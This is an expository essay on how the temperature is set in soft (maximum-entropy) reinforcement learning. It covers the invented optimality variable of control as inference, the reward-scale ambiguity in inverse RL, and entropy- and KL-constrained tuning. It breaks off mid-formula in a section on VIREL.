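# How the reward temperature is set in soft reinforcement learning: invented optimality and real events with calibrated probabilities

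## Soft reinforcement learning and the pretended observation of optimality

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for making a series of decisions when each decision affects the situation in which the next is made. A program, called the agent, is in some state s, takes an action a, receives a number r(s,a) called the reward, and moves to a new state. Its policy, π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state, and a whole run of states and actions is a trajectory, τ. In the standard problem, which Murphy (2024) covers at length in *Reinforcement Learning*, the goal is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards.

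That goal gives the agent no reason to act randomly. If one action is better than the others by a hair, the best policy takes it every time. Soft reinforcement learning, also known as maximum entropy reinforcement learning, changes the goal by adding a bonus for randomness. The agent now maximises the expected sum of

r(s,a) + α H(π(·|s))

where H is the entropy of the policy, −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s). Entropy is zero for a policy that always does the same thing and log 2, or 0.693 nats (natural-log units), for a coin flip between two actions. The number α is the temperature. It works as an exchange rate between reward and entropy, and as Blumenthal, Claussen and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics*, point out, it has the same units as the reward.

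The randomness is wanted mostly for exploration. Blumenthal and colleagues give the example of a warehouse robot that can reach its goal by a long, safe detour or by a short route with a small penalty. The robot may break down at any moment, so the short route is better. But a learner that always takes whatever looks best so far can settle on the detour and never discover that. An entropy bonus keeps some probability on the short route.

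One could simply add the bonus, but "control as inference" derives it from ordinary probability theory. This derivation requires pretending that somebody has observed the agent's behaviour to be optimal.

### Building the model

The derivation uses Bayes' rule and the KL divergence. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis after an observation by multiplying its prior probability by the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true, then rescaling so that the probabilities of all hypotheses sum to one. The KL divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q), measures how far a distribution p is from a distribution q. It is zero when they match and positive otherwise. If q is uniform over n actions, the divergence equals log n − H(p), where H(p) is the entropy of p, so the closer p is to uniform by this measure, the higher its entropy.

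*Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) gives the version that most later work follows. It starts with a chain in which a state s and an action a lead to a next state s′ with probability p(s′|s,a), called the dynamics. Actions are drawn from a default policy π0(a|s), which describes behaviour before the reward has any influence. Levine makes the default policy uniform, which loses no generality because a default that favours some actions has the same effect as adding a suitable bonus to their reward.

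So far the reward appears nowhere. Levine therefore attaches to every step a yes/no variable O, the optimality variable, where O=1 reads as "this step was optimal". Its probability is a matter of definition:

P(O=1|s,a) = exp(r(s,a))

Nobody observes O, and no record could confirm its value. The modeller treats O as if it had been observed to equal 1 at every step, then uses Bayes' rule to infer which actions the agent probably took. Levine admits that the definition may at first look "peculiar and arbitrary" and defends it by the results that follow.

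The exponential of a positive number is larger than 1, so exp(r) is a probability only if rewards are never positive. A reward of 0 then means optimality is certain, a reward of −1 means it has probability 0.368, and a reward of −5 means it has probability 0.007. If rewards have an upper limit, subtracting that limit from every reward makes them all zero or negative. In a task with a fixed number of steps, this multiplies the weight of every trajectory by the same factor, which cancels when Bayes' rule normalizes the weights.

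Alternatively, Levine notes, one can treat exp(r) as a weight that need not be a probability, and can even delete O from the model, as Brian Ziebart did in 2010, without changing the inference. Murphy likewise calls the likelihood "really just a non-negative weighting term". The optimality variable is a way of explaining the method, and it mainly lets people describe the inference as "conditioning".

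Now condition on O=1 at every step. Write P0(τ) for the probability of a trajectory under the default policy. Bayes' rule multiplies it by exp(r) for each step, and a product of exponentials is the exponential of a sum:

P(τ | O=1 throughout) ∝ P0(τ) × exp(total reward along τ)

The exponential is also convenient because it turns the sum of rewards along a trajectory into a product of probabilities.

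Suppose the dynamics are deterministic, so each action in each state has exactly one result and a sequence of actions fixes the trajectory. With a uniform default and the same number of actions in every state, all sequences start out equally likely. After conditioning, their probabilities are proportional to the exponential of their total reward, so a sequence with one more unit of total reward than another is about 2.72 times as probable. The most probable sequence is the one an ordinary planner would choose, but every other feasible sequence keeps some probability.

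### The temperature

The definition of O above has no temperature in it. Most versions put one in:

P(O=1|s,a) = exp(r(s,a)/α)

In a single decision between two actions with rewards 1 and 0 and a uniform default, conditioning on O=1 gives the better action probability exp(1/α) / (exp(1/α) + 1). (Strictly, the rewards should be 0 and −1, but the shift cancels, as just explained.)

| Temperature α | Odds, better to worse action | Probability of the better action | Entropy of the policy (nats) |
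|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.105 to 1 | 0.525 | 0.692 |
| 1 | 2.718 to 1 | 0.731 | 0.582 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 to 1 | 0.99995 | 0.0005 |

The two actions, their rewards and the pretended observation are the same in every row. At α=10 the agent chooses the two actions with nearly equal probability. At α=0.1 it takes the worse action about once in 22,000 tries. Levine notes that as α goes to zero, the solution approaches that of standard reinforcement learning. As α increases, the policy approaches the default.

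### Soft values

An agent that acts one step at a time needs a policy, and a distribution over whole plans is an awkward form for one. Levine gets the policy by working backward from the last step. Let β(s,a) be the probability that O=1 from now to the end, given state s and action a, when later actions follow the default. Let β(s) be the average of β(s,a) over the default policy. Bayes' rule then gives the action probabilities directly:

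π(a|s) = π0(a|s) β(s,a) / β(s)

At the last step β(s,a) is exp(r(s,a)/α). At any earlier step it is exp(r(s,a)/α) times β(s′), where s′ is the one state that the action leads to. These numbers become familiar after taking logarithms. Put Q(s,a) = α log β(s,a) and V(s) = α log β(s), and the recursion reads:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s′)

V(s) = α log Σ π0(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/α)

π(a|s) = π0(a|s) exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/α)

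The first line is the Bellman equation of ordinary reinforcement learning, which says that an action is worth its immediate reward plus the value of the state it leads to. The second line is where the "soft" comes from. Ordinary reinforcement learning sets V(s) to the largest Q(s,a). Here V(s) is close to that maximum when the differences between actions are large compared with α, and close to the plain average under the default when they are small. (Many texts leave out π0 and take a sum where this version takes an average. With n actions in every state that adds a constant, α log n for each remaining step, and leaves the policy alone.)

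A two-step example shows the difference. The agent first goes left or right, for no reward. In the left room, both actions give a reward of 1. The right room has the two actions from the table, which give rewards of 1 and 0. Ordinary reinforcement learning values the rooms equally, since the best action in each gives 1. At α=1, the soft value of the left room is 1 and that of the right room is log((e+1)/2), or 0.620, because a soft policy sometimes takes the worse action there. The agent therefore goes left with probability 0.594. Counting whole trajectories gives the same answer. The four trajectories have weights e, e, e and 1, and the two on the left have 2e/(3e+1) of the total, or 0.594.

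### What the resulting policy maximises

It remains to show that this policy is the one that the entropy bonus asks for. Take any policy π and compare its distribution over trajectories with the posterior, using the KL divergence. The posterior is P0(τ) exp(total reward/α) / Z, where Z is the probability that O=1 throughout. The dynamics enter the trajectory probabilities under π and under π0 in exactly the same way, so they cancel in the ratio. Only the policies and the rewards survive, and after multiplying through by α:

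α × (divergence from the posterior) = α log Z − expected sum of [ r(s,a) − α KL(π(·|s)‖π0(·|s)) ]

The term α log Z does not depend on π, so minimizing the divergence is equivalent to maximizing expected reward minus α times the KL divergence from the default policy. For a uniform default, the negative KL divergence is the entropy minus log n, so up to a constant this is the objective given at the start, expected reward plus α times entropy.

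We can check this on the single decision with α=1. Always taking the better action gives a reward of 1 and a penalty of 0.693 for leaving the default, so the net score is 0.307. Staying with the coin flip gives an expected reward of 0.5 and no penalty. The conditioned policy takes the better action with probability 0.731, which gives an expected reward of 0.731 and a penalty of 0.111. Its score of 0.620 equals the soft value V from the recursion, and no other mixture scores higher.

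With deterministic dynamics, the policy matches the posterior exactly and the divergence is zero. In a stochastic environment the match is no longer exact, because the posterior also gives lucky transitions too much probability, which makes the policy risk-seeking. The usual remedy is to hold the dynamics fixed and let only the policy change.

### Where the construction comes from

Several people arrived at this mathematics from different directions. *Model Predictive Control via Probabilistic Inference* (Honda, 2025) begins its history with Bert Kappen's path integral control in 2005. At about the same time, Emanuel Todorov was working on control problems in which the controller sets the probabilities of the next state directly. *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control* (2012) explains that this alone would make the problem trivial, because the controller would put all the probability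 on the state with the lowest cost. Todorov therefore added to the cost the KL divergence from the "passive" dynamics, meaning what the system does when left alone. In the version of these problems in *Latent Kullback Leibler Control for Continuous-State Systems using Probabilistic Graphical Models* (2014), a free parameter multiplies the state cost and balances it against the divergence, as 1/α does.

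Kappen and colleagues found in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem* (2009) that the solution to such a problem is the free dynamics multiplied by the exponentiated costs and normalised. This is the same posterior formula, with costs in place of rewards and no optimality variable.

The yes/no variable appears in Marc Toussaint's work on planning trajectories for robots. Rawlik, Toussaint and Vijayakumar (2012), in *On Stochastic Optimal Control and Reinforcement Learning by Approximate Inference*, restate it with costs C in place of rewards. Their binary "task variable" has probability exp(−ηC), where η is "some constant" analogous to an inverse temperature in physics, and they call the observations "artificial". Their contribution was to work out how the inference problem relates to ordinary control. Repeating the soft step, each time with the last policy as the new default,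 lowers the expected cost to the minimum that ordinary control would reach. This works for any positive η, which in their bound affects only how fast the cost falls. In a single pass, though, η has the same effect as 1/α in the table.

Ziebart came to the subject partly through the inverse problem of inferring someone's reward from their behaviour. Levine's tutorial later brought these lines of work together in one notation and has been the usual reference since.

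The construction is still taught in this form. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, introduces the same binary variable with the same exponential, under a temperature τ, and says that this is "a modeling assumption, not a derivation from first principles". Rawat adds that the exponential is chosen so that the posterior will match entropy-regularised reinforcement learning, so the entropy bonus in the result follows from that choice. Honda calls the variable "virtual" and mentions that other likelihoods are possible, such as the threshold that one well-known planning method effectively uses to count only trajectories on the good side of a cutoff. Research papers also start from the construction. *FLAG* (2026), on maximum entropy reinforcement learning with flow policies, begins with optimality variables whose joint probability is proportional to the exponential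 of the discounted reward divided by α. Blumenthal and colleagues do without the variable and reweight the default trajectories directly, but they describe maximum entropy as a "postulate" of the method, with no underlying physical principle.

People tolerate the pretence because it is useful. Murphy's main reason is that it allows learning from data that another policy collected, without the high-variance corrections this usually needs. Rawat values it because any advance in approximate inference becomes a candidate algorithm for reinforcement learning.

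*Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (2023) calls Levine's tutorial the clearest summary of the approach but objects that the approach does no valid inference about optimality. If an agent is unsure how its environment works, each action has some probability of being the best one, and the exponentiated reward does not give that probability. The resulting algorithms can give too little probability to optimal actions and can choose actions that have no chance of being optimal. In the table above, for example, the worse action gets probability 0.475 at α=10, although the rewards are known and its chance of being optimal is therefore zero. I think the objection is right about what O means, but it matters less for the policy, which still maximises reward plus α times entropy however O is interpreted.

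But then the numbers in the table need some other justification. If optimality were a real observation, one could estimate its likelihood by checking how often it follows each action. Because it is invented, 0.525, 0.731 and 0.99995 all follow correctly from Bayes' rule for the same two actions. Levine remarks that 1/α can always be multiplied into the reward, so choosing a temperature is the same as choosing the size of the reward. This leaves open what, if anything, determines how big r should be.

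## Why the scale of the reward is left open

Four things could in principle determine the scale of the reward, but none does: the agent's preferences, its behaviour, the rules of probability, and records of how often O occurs.

### Preferences have no unit

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to turn preferences into numbers. Suppose someone likes apples best, then oranges, then nothing, and is indifferent between a certain orange and a one-in-three chance of an apple. Utilities of 3, 1 and 0 fit these preferences, because the gamble has an expected utility of 1/3 × 3 = 1, the same as the orange. If her preferences among all such gambles meet a few consistency conditions, utilities can be assigned so that she always picks the option with the highest expected utility.

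But 35, 15 and 5 describe her preferences equally well. These are the old numbers times 10, plus 5, and the gamble's expected value still equals the orange's value: 1/3 × 35 + 2/3 × 5 = 15. Any positive multiplier and any added constant would work.

Adding 5 to each utility leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies every exp(U) by e⁵, which cancels when the probabilities are normalised. Multiplying each utility by 10 does change them, because it raises every exp(U) to the tenth power. With utilities of 3 and 1, the odds of apple over orange are e², or about 7.4 to 1. With 35 and 15, they are e²⁰, or about 485 million to 1. Her preferences are the same in both cases, so we cannot use them to choose between the odds.

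Commenters argued about this under the blog post *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Understand Friston On Free Energy* (Alexander, 2018), which tried to explain the work of the neuroscientist Karl Friston. In Friston's work, an organism's goals take the form of probabilities for outcomes. Alexander had asked elsewhere what probabilities could correspond to a goal like "maximize paperclips". Paul Christiano, an AI researcher commenting as paulfchristiano, replied that this one was easy because a utility function U(w) over possible worlds w corresponds to P(w) ∝ exp(U(w)). Each extra paperclip might make a world 10% more likely, or twice as likely for someone who really wants paperclips.

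A paperclip has a utility of log 1.1 = 0.095 for the mild enthusiast and log 2 = 0.693 for the keen one. Yet if both care only about paperclips, they will make the same choice between any two gambles on them. A commenter called vV_Vv objected that multiplying a utility function by any positive number changes the exponentiated distribution but not the preferences.

vV_Vv gave an example. The world ends up in state 0, with utility 0.001, or in state 1, with utility 0. Action A leads to state 0 with probability 99% and action B with probability 50%, so anyone maximising expected utility takes A. Exponentiating the utilities gives a target distribution P that is almost even, 0.50025 against 0.49975. vV_Vv then took the log of the probability that each action gives to each state, and averaged it over P:

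A: 0.50025 × log 0.99 + 0.49975 × log 0.01 = −2.306

B: log 0.5 = −0.693

B wins, because an even split of outcomes looks more like P.

The arithmetic is right, but it averages over P. Christiano's statement that maximising expected log-probability is the same as maximising expected utility is true if one instead averages log P over the action's outcomes. A then scores −0.69266 and B scores −0.69315, so A leads by 0.00049, exactly its lead in expected utility. vV_Vv agreed that A wins under this averaging, but said that inference normally averages over P.

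Christiano answered that "to get behavior you need preferences + temperature", and said this was what he had meant by wanting something a little or a lot. He also agreed that his formula favoured actions with unpredictable results, and suggested weighting each sequence of actions by the exponential of its expected utility. The table applies all three rules to vV_Vv's example, with the utility of state 0 multiplied by 1,000 and by 10,000.

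| Utility of state 0 | Choice by expected utility | Choice by vV_Vv's score | Probability of A under Christiano's revised rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | A | B | 0.5001 |
| 1 | A | B | 0.620 |
| 10 | A | A | 0.993 |

The preferences are the same in every row. vV_Vv's score switches to A once the utility of state 0 passes about 1.75. Christiano's revision is an improvement because it favours A throughout, but how strongly it favours A still depends on a number that the preferences do not determine.

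Eli Sennesh, another commenter, saw an advantage in how Friston's approach measures goal-seeking and exploration in the same units, nats, which gives a principled way to trade one against the other. But Sennesh added that this works "once you've specified how concentrated the probability mass is" on the goals. Specifying that amounts to choosing the temperature.

A commenter called Bird Concept asked Sennesh why someone who values apples at 3 and oranges at 1 should want a 75/25 mixture, when apples are better. Sennesh asked in reply why such a person would claim to value oranges at 1 at all. But the 1 has a clear meaning for someone who always takes the apple when she can. It means, for example, that she would rather have an orange than a 30% chance of an apple, which doesn't imply that she wants oranges a quarter of the time.

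### What behaviour can reveal

The agent's behavior alone does not determine the temperature. In the soft recursion from the previous section, multiplying every reward and α by 10 also multiplies every Q and V by 10. The policy depends only on (Q − V)/α, so every action keeps its probability. This is why, as Levine notes, an explicit temperature adds no generality.

The ambiguity is a practical nuisance in inverse reinforcement learning, where researchers watch an agent and try to work out its rewards. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, found every reward function that could lie behind a given soft policy. In the notation used here, with a uniform default, it is

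r(s,a) = α log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

where γ is a discount factor, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and v is any function of the state. Whatever v one picks turns out to be the soft value function of the resulting problem.

Suppose an agent takes the better of two actions 73.1% of the time. Setting v to zero gives the actions rewards of −0.313α and −1.313α, where α is the temperature. These rewards differ by α, so the agent's choices are consistent with both a reward gap of 1 at a temperature of 1 and a gap of 10 at a temperature of 10.

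Cao and colleagues assume that the observer knows α. Even then, n states and k actions give nk unknown rewards but only n(k − 1) independent action probabilities, so n numbers remain free. An unknown temperature generally adds one more free number.

Observing the agent in more environments or under more discount factors removes most of this freedom, but not the part that comes from the temperature. Cao and colleagues prove that an observer can recover the reward up to an added constant from behaviour under two discount factors or in two sufficiently different environments. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives conditions for the same result with two experts, and shows that observing more experts cannot reveal the constant. These results require a known temperature. Otherwise, the observer can multiply the reward and the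 temperature by the same number without changing the predicted policy in any environment or under any discount factor.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves a related theorem that, "for any" given temperature, the policy determines the reward except for two kinds of change. Shaping adds a bonus for arriving in a state and takes it back on leaving, and redistribution moves reward between possible next states without changing the average. Rescaling is missing from this list only because the theorem assumes a given temperature.

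In practice, researchers choose the temperature by convention. According to Cao and colleagues, the usual maximum entropy method tacitly sets it to 1. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does the same by omitting the temperature from the formula above. When demonstrators differ in skill, researchers have to choose several temperatures. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) analyses a standard method that fixes them all before fitting the reward, possibly with a formula based on how far from optimal each demonstrator is assumed to be.

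Another option is to fix the size of the reward and estimate the temperature. Zhu, Fang and Zheng (2026), in *TRAIL-IRL*, do this with 140 autumn migration records from 79 white storks to separate where a bird is trying to go from how consistently it goes there. Different pairs of reward and temperature can produce the same movements, so they first centre and normalise the rewards. Their best-fitting model has four sets of rewards, each paired with the same three temperatures.

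The estimated temperatures are real findings about the birds, but their units depend on how the rewards are normalised. If two storks share a goal and one has twice the temperature of the other, that ratio holds under any normalisation. Comparing a stork that heads southwest with one that stays in the north is harder, because a different normalisation could scale one bird's rewards more than the other's and make equal temperatures unequal.

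If an observer already knows the rewards, perhaps because they are payments in dollars, the observer can infer α, in dollars, from a person's choices. It describes how erratically that person chooses. But a designer building a new agent has no record of its choices, and a person's α doesn't show how erratically the new agent should choose.

### Every temperature gives valid probabilities

The rules of probability might still rule out some temperatures. But once the designer has shifted the rewards so that the largest is zero, exp(r/α) lies between 0 and 1 for every positive α. Take two actions with rewards of 0 and −1. The better one has P(O=1) = 1 whatever the temperature. For the worse one:

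| Temperature α | P(O=1), worse action | P(O=0), worse action |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.905 | 0.095 |
| 1 | 0.368 | 0.632 |
| 0.1 | 0.000045 | 0.999955 |

Each row sums to one, and Bayes' rule works equally well with any of them. If three modellers each picked a different row, each would have an internally consistent set of probabilities.

Kobayashi and Yoshizawa (2021) define the probability of optimality this way in *Optimization Algorithm for Feedback and Feedforward Policies towards Robot Control*. They don't derive a value for the temperature and call it a hyperparameter, a setting that the user of an algorithm has to choose or tune.

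So coherence restricts only the shift, which makes no difference to the policy, and leaves the scale alone.

### Nobody can count optimal steps

Two coherent weather forecasters can disagree about the chance of rain tomorrow, and the records of a few hundred forecasts will show which of them is better calibrated, but no such records exist for the optimality variable O.

Statisticians can often work with a variable they never see because it affects things they do see. A doctor may have no direct test for a disease, but the disease causes symptoms, so different assumptions about how common it is imply different numbers of patients with a rash. In Levine's model, states and actions affect O, but O affects nothing. Adding up the probabilities for O=1 and O=0 therefore gives each trajectory its original probability P0(τ), whatever the temperature. Any record of what happened under the default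 policy is exactly as probable at α=0.1 as at α=10, and a longer record would be no more informative.

Practitioners sensibly train agents at several temperatures and keep the one that does best. This compares how useful the temperatures are by a standard such as total reward or speed of learning, but it does not test whether a step with reward −1 is "optimal" 37% of the time.

### Conditioning on non-optimality

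The choice of upper bound has not mattered so far, because the shift cancels. Levine remarks that the weight given to O=0 "doesn't matter, since we always condition" on O=1. But some algorithms also condition on O=0, and for those the upper bound matters a good deal.

Takahashi, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Weber-Fechner Law in Temporal Difference learning derived from Control as Inference*, use

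P(O=1|s,a) = exp(β(Q(s,a) − R̄))

P(O=0|s,a) = 1 − exp(β(Q(s,a) − R̄))

where β is 1/α and R̄ is an upper bound on the rewards and returns. Bayes' rule then gives two policies: what the agent probably did if it behaved optimally, and what it probably did if it did not. Training pulls the agent's policy towards the optimal one and pushes it away from the non-optimal one.

In the optimal policy, exp(−βR̄) appears above and below the line and cancels. In the non-optimal policy it sits inside "1 minus" and stays. Suppose two actions have values of 1 and 0, the default is uniform, and β is 1:

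| Upper bound R̄ | Probability of the better action given O=1 | Probability of the worse action given O=0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.731 | 0.578 |
| 5 | 0.731 | 0.503 |

If the bound equals the value of the better action, that action is certain to be optimal, so a non-optimal outcome (O=0) means the agent took the worse one. If the bound is far above both values, both actions almost always count as non-optimal, so O=0 gives very little information about which one the agent took.

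In most learning problems, nobody knows the bound R̄. Takahashi and colleagues explain that earlier work dealt with this by letting β go to infinity, which removes the term that depends on the bound and leaves the standard learning rule. If the term is kept, the same prediction error causes a larger update when the estimated value is close to R̄ than when it is far below. They compare this to the Weber-Fechner law in psychology, by which people notice a small change more easily in a weak stimulus than in a strong one. Estimating the bound from experience doesn't work well, since the estimate tends to be too low and may keep changing, which makes learning unstable. Their algorithm avoids the problem by handling rewards and punishments separately and changing the definition of optimality.

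Kobayashi and Yoshizawa also compare optimal and non-optimal behaviour, and remove the unknown bound C from the training objective by multiplying the objective by 1 − exp((V(s) − C)/α). This factor depends on the state, so multiplying by it changes how much each state counts in training. The result may still be a good way to train a robot, but the bound does not cancel as it does with O=1, and the temperature still has to be chosen.

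Using both values of O widens the choice of scale, even though the model then makes more use of the probabilities it assigns. The modeller has to choose one number that the problem does not supply when she uses O=1 alone, and she may have to choose two when she uses both values.

### Declaring the reward to be a log-probability

A modeller could reply that she defines r(s,a) as log P(O=1|s,a), not as a utility. The temperature is then 1 by definition.

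This is consistent, and close to how Levine presents the method. He writes that it gives the reward function an appealing probabilistic interpretation. He describes reward design as often "as much art as science", and suggests that this interpretation may one day make it more systematic.

But the declaration commits her to a specific probability for each reward. A reward of −3 now means that a step has a 5% chance of being optimal, and each extra unit of reward multiplies the probability of O=1 by 2.72. Rewards add up along a trajectory, so ten steps with a reward of −0.1 each must be exactly as likely to be optimal throughout as a single step with a reward of −1. She also can't change the units of reward without changing the probabilities. Suppose a delivery robot has a fast route and a slow one, and the slow one costs a dollar more. If she writes the rewards in dollars, the fast route is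 2.72 times as likely to be optimal. If she writes them in cents, it is e¹⁰⁰ times as likely, a number with 44 digits. If she only wanted the highest expected reward, the choice between dollars and cents wouldn't change which route is best.

Now suppose a colleague with the same preferences writes the rewards in cents. With the fast route's reward set to zero, she says the slow route is optimal 37% of the time, and he says it practically never is. To settle this the way forecasters settle an argument about rain, they would have to count the days on which the slow route was optimal. If "optimal" has its usual meaning, there are no such days as long as the fast route is open, and her 37% is wrong. If it means "whatever has probability exp(r)", neither of them can be wrong, and there is nothing to count. She still chose a temperature when she decided to write the rewards in dollars.

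## What a temperature can mean when no event stands behind it

Even if nobody can check a temperature against a record of optimal steps, it may still represent something else. An engineer might set α to keep a robot trying new movements, or to reflect how much effort it takes to find the best action. Such a reading ties α to another quantity, which makes α as factual or as arbitrary as that quantity.

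### A limit on randomness

Soft actor-critic is a popular algorithm in which one neural network, the actor, chooses actions and another, the critic, estimates their soft values. Users originally had to set the temperature by hand. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, report that a bad choice "can drastically degrade performance" and that the right choice depends on the scale of the reward. In their revised version, the user picks a target entropy and the algorithm adjusts the temperature α to meet it.

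*Regularization of Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms with Automatic Temperature Adjustment* (2023) writes the problem out. The agent maximises its expected total reward, subject at every step to

E[−log π(a|s)] ≥ H0

where H0 is the lowest average entropy allowed. The usual way to solve such a problem is to charge the agent a price for falling short of H0, called a Lagrange multiplier, and to adjust the price until the constraint holds. For a given price α, the agent maximises reward plus α × (entropy − H0). Since H0 is a constant, this is the soft objective again. *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which applies the method to robots, likewise identifies the multiplier with the temperature. During training α falls while the policy is more random than the target and rises while it is less random.

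If the two actions have rewards 1 and 0 and the target entropy is 0.5 nats, the policy must choose the better action with probability 0.80. Those are odds of 4 to 1, so α must be 1/log 4, or 0.72. If someone converts the rewards from dollars to cents, they become 100 and 0. With the same target, α becomes 72 and the policy doesn't change.

The multiplier also measures how much expected reward the agent would gain per nat if the target were slightly lower. Lowering the target from 0.50 to 0.49 nats raises expected reward by about 0.01 × 0.72 = 0.0072.

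When several states share one α, the policy is more random where choosing the worse action loses less. Suppose the agent spends half its time in a state where the better action is worth 1 more than the other, and half in a state where it is worth only 0.1 more. For the policy's entropy to average 0.5 nats, α has to be 0.443. The agent then takes the better action with probability 0.905 where the gap is large and 0.556 where it is small. Haarnoja and colleagues match the target to an average over the states that the agent visits, although *Mind Your Entropy* (2025) describes automatic tuning as keeping the policy's entropy near the target "across all situations".

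Somebody still has to choose the target entropy, which Murphy lists as a hyperparameter. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a common default, minus the number of action dimensions, which is −7 for a robot arm with seven motors. Entropy can be negative here because the actions are continuous. A uniform distribution over an interval of width w has entropy log w, which equals −1 when w is about 0.37, so the default corresponds to a spread of roughly that size in each motor's command. If the engineer measures joint angles in degrees instead of radians, 0.37 means 0.37 of a degree, and the same target requires a policy 57 times as precise. The method now depends on the units of action instead of the units of reward. This is tolerable in practice because actions are scaled by convention.

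Ignoring the scale of the reward also has a drawback when the scale is informative. If the penalty for every mistake really becomes 100 times as large, an agent with a fixed α will make fewer mistakes, but an agent with an entropy target of 0.5 nats will still make the wrong choice one time in five.

Other algorithms limit how far the policy may move from a reference policy. Relative entropy policy search and maximum a posteriori policy optimisation (MPO) are the best-known examples, and people who train language models face the same choice between a KL limit and a KL coefficient. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation from Suboptimal Experts* (2020) states the problem for a single state: maximise the expected value of Q(s,a) while keeping KL(π‖π0) at or below a bound ε. The solution is the familiar one, π0(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/α) normalised, and α is the number that minimises

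g(α) = αε + α log Σ π0(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/α)

The slope of g is ε minus the actual divergence, which *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Hybrid Action Spaces* (2026) derives for an average over states. When the divergence exceeds ε, the slope is negative, so minimising g raises α until the divergence equals ε. In the two-action example, a bound of 0.1 nats gives α = 1.06 and a probability of 0.72 for the better action. A bound above 0.693 nats never binds, because even a policy that always takes the better action satisfies it, and α goes to zero.

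*SPO* (2024) prefers to choose ε rather than α because ε is "practically less sensitive to reward scale". The dexterous manipulation work starts its search for α at the typical spread of the Q values, so that α begins in the right units. *V-MPO* (2019) describes the bound as a trust region, a neighbourhood of the old policy within which the new one must stay. That purpose differs from soft actor-critic's. The reference policy moves after every update, and repeated soft steps can reach the ordinary optimum at any positive temperature, as Rawlik and colleagues showed. So ε mainly governs how fast and how safely the agent learns, and has little bearing on how random its final policy should be.

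In both families of algorithm, the user's choice of bound determines α, and that bound is a preference or a rule of thumb. No measurement shows, for example, that a robot arm's entropy should be −7. But a bound can also come from measurement, as in the dice example that Gottwald and Braun (2020) use to explain the multiplier in *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution*. If many throws have averaged 2 dots, the principle of maximum entropy is to choose the distribution with the highest entropy among those with that average. This gives n dots a probability proportional to exp(−βn). The inverse temperature β must be the value that produces the measured average, here 0.63, so each extra dot multiplies the probability by 0.53. Anyone can check the average by throwing the dice again, and β is as well founded as that average.

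### A price for information

Finding the best action takes effort, and α can be the amount of reward an agent gives up for each unit of that effort. Gottwald and Braun trace this reading to economics, where the same trade-off between utility and entropy describes people who choose somewhat randomly because their resources are limited. In one version, called rational inattention, a person can learn as much as she likes before choosing, but loses some utility for each nat of information she acquires.

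Suppose a $1 prize is in one of two boxes, each equally likely, and a player can buy information about where it is for $1 per nat. Her best plan is to buy just enough to pick the right box with probability 0.731. This takes 0.111 nats, because her uncertainty falls from 0.693 nats to 0.582. She pays 11 cents and expects to win 73, which leaves her with 62 cents on average, compared with 50 for guessing. These numbers match the single decision at α=1 in the first section, where 0.111 was merely a penalty for leaving the default policy. At half the price, her best plan would find the prize with probability 0.881.

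Treating the temperature as a price per nat fixes the scale. The price is in dollars per nat, so switching to cents multiplies both the prize and the price by 100 and leaves the policy unchanged. It also doesn't require pretending that an event was observed. But it works only if the cost is real and roughly proportional to the number of nats, which is doubtful for a computer program. Once a program has computed the values of two actions, picking the larger one takes no more computation than drawing from a soft policy. A designer who cares about electricity or delay can measure them, and has no reason to expect them to vary with the KL divergence.

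The assumption is more plausible for people and animals, and Gottwald and Braun cite several experimental tests of such models. They also distinguish models of what an agent does while reasoning from "as if" models, which only reproduce its behaviour. In an "as if" model, the penalty per unit of information is fitted to the observed choices, so, like any α inferred from behaviour, it doesn't carry over to a new agent.

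### A measure of the learner's own error

An agent that is still learning also has reason to act randomly because its estimates may be wrong. *VIREL* (Fellows, Mahajan and colleagues, 2018) ties the temperature to the size of that error. It begins with an example in which a fixed temperature makes the agent learn the wrong behaviour.

The agent can take a reward of 1, after which it has no meaningful choices, or enter a room with k doors and get no reward whichever door it chooses. It should take the reward. But an agent that earns a bonus for entropy also values the room, because choosing among k equally worthless doors gives log k nats of entropy. Without discounting, the probability that it enters the room is k / (k + exp(1/α)).

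| Doors in the room | Enters the room at α=1 | Enters the room at α=0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.786 | 0.0005 |
| 100 | 0.974 | 0.005 |
| 1,000,000 | more than 0.999 | 0.978 |

One can usually make a soft policy deterministic by always taking its most probable action. That fails here whenever k exceeds exp(1/α), because the most probable action is then the worthless one. For any fixed temperature, enough doors will cause this failure.

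The example relies on a bonus for raw entropy. With a uniform default policy and a KL penalty, as in the recursion in the first section, a room of worthless doors is worth exactly zero, and at α=1 the agent takes the reward with probability 0.731 however many doors there are. But the KL version undervalues a room with one good door among many bad ones. Suppose one of 100 doors hides a reward of 1 and the agent knows which. If the alternative is a sure reward of 0.5, the agent should enter the room. But at α=1 the soft value of the room is log((e + 99)/100), about 0.017, so the agent takes the sure 0.5 with probability 0.618. In either version, a suitable temperature depends on how many bad options the environment contains, and Fellows and colleagues point out that designers often know too little about the environment to choose one.

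They therefore let the agent compute its temperature as it learns. The Bellman residual is the amount by which the agent's current estimates violate the Bellman equation. VIREL sets

α = (c/2) × (mean squared residual)

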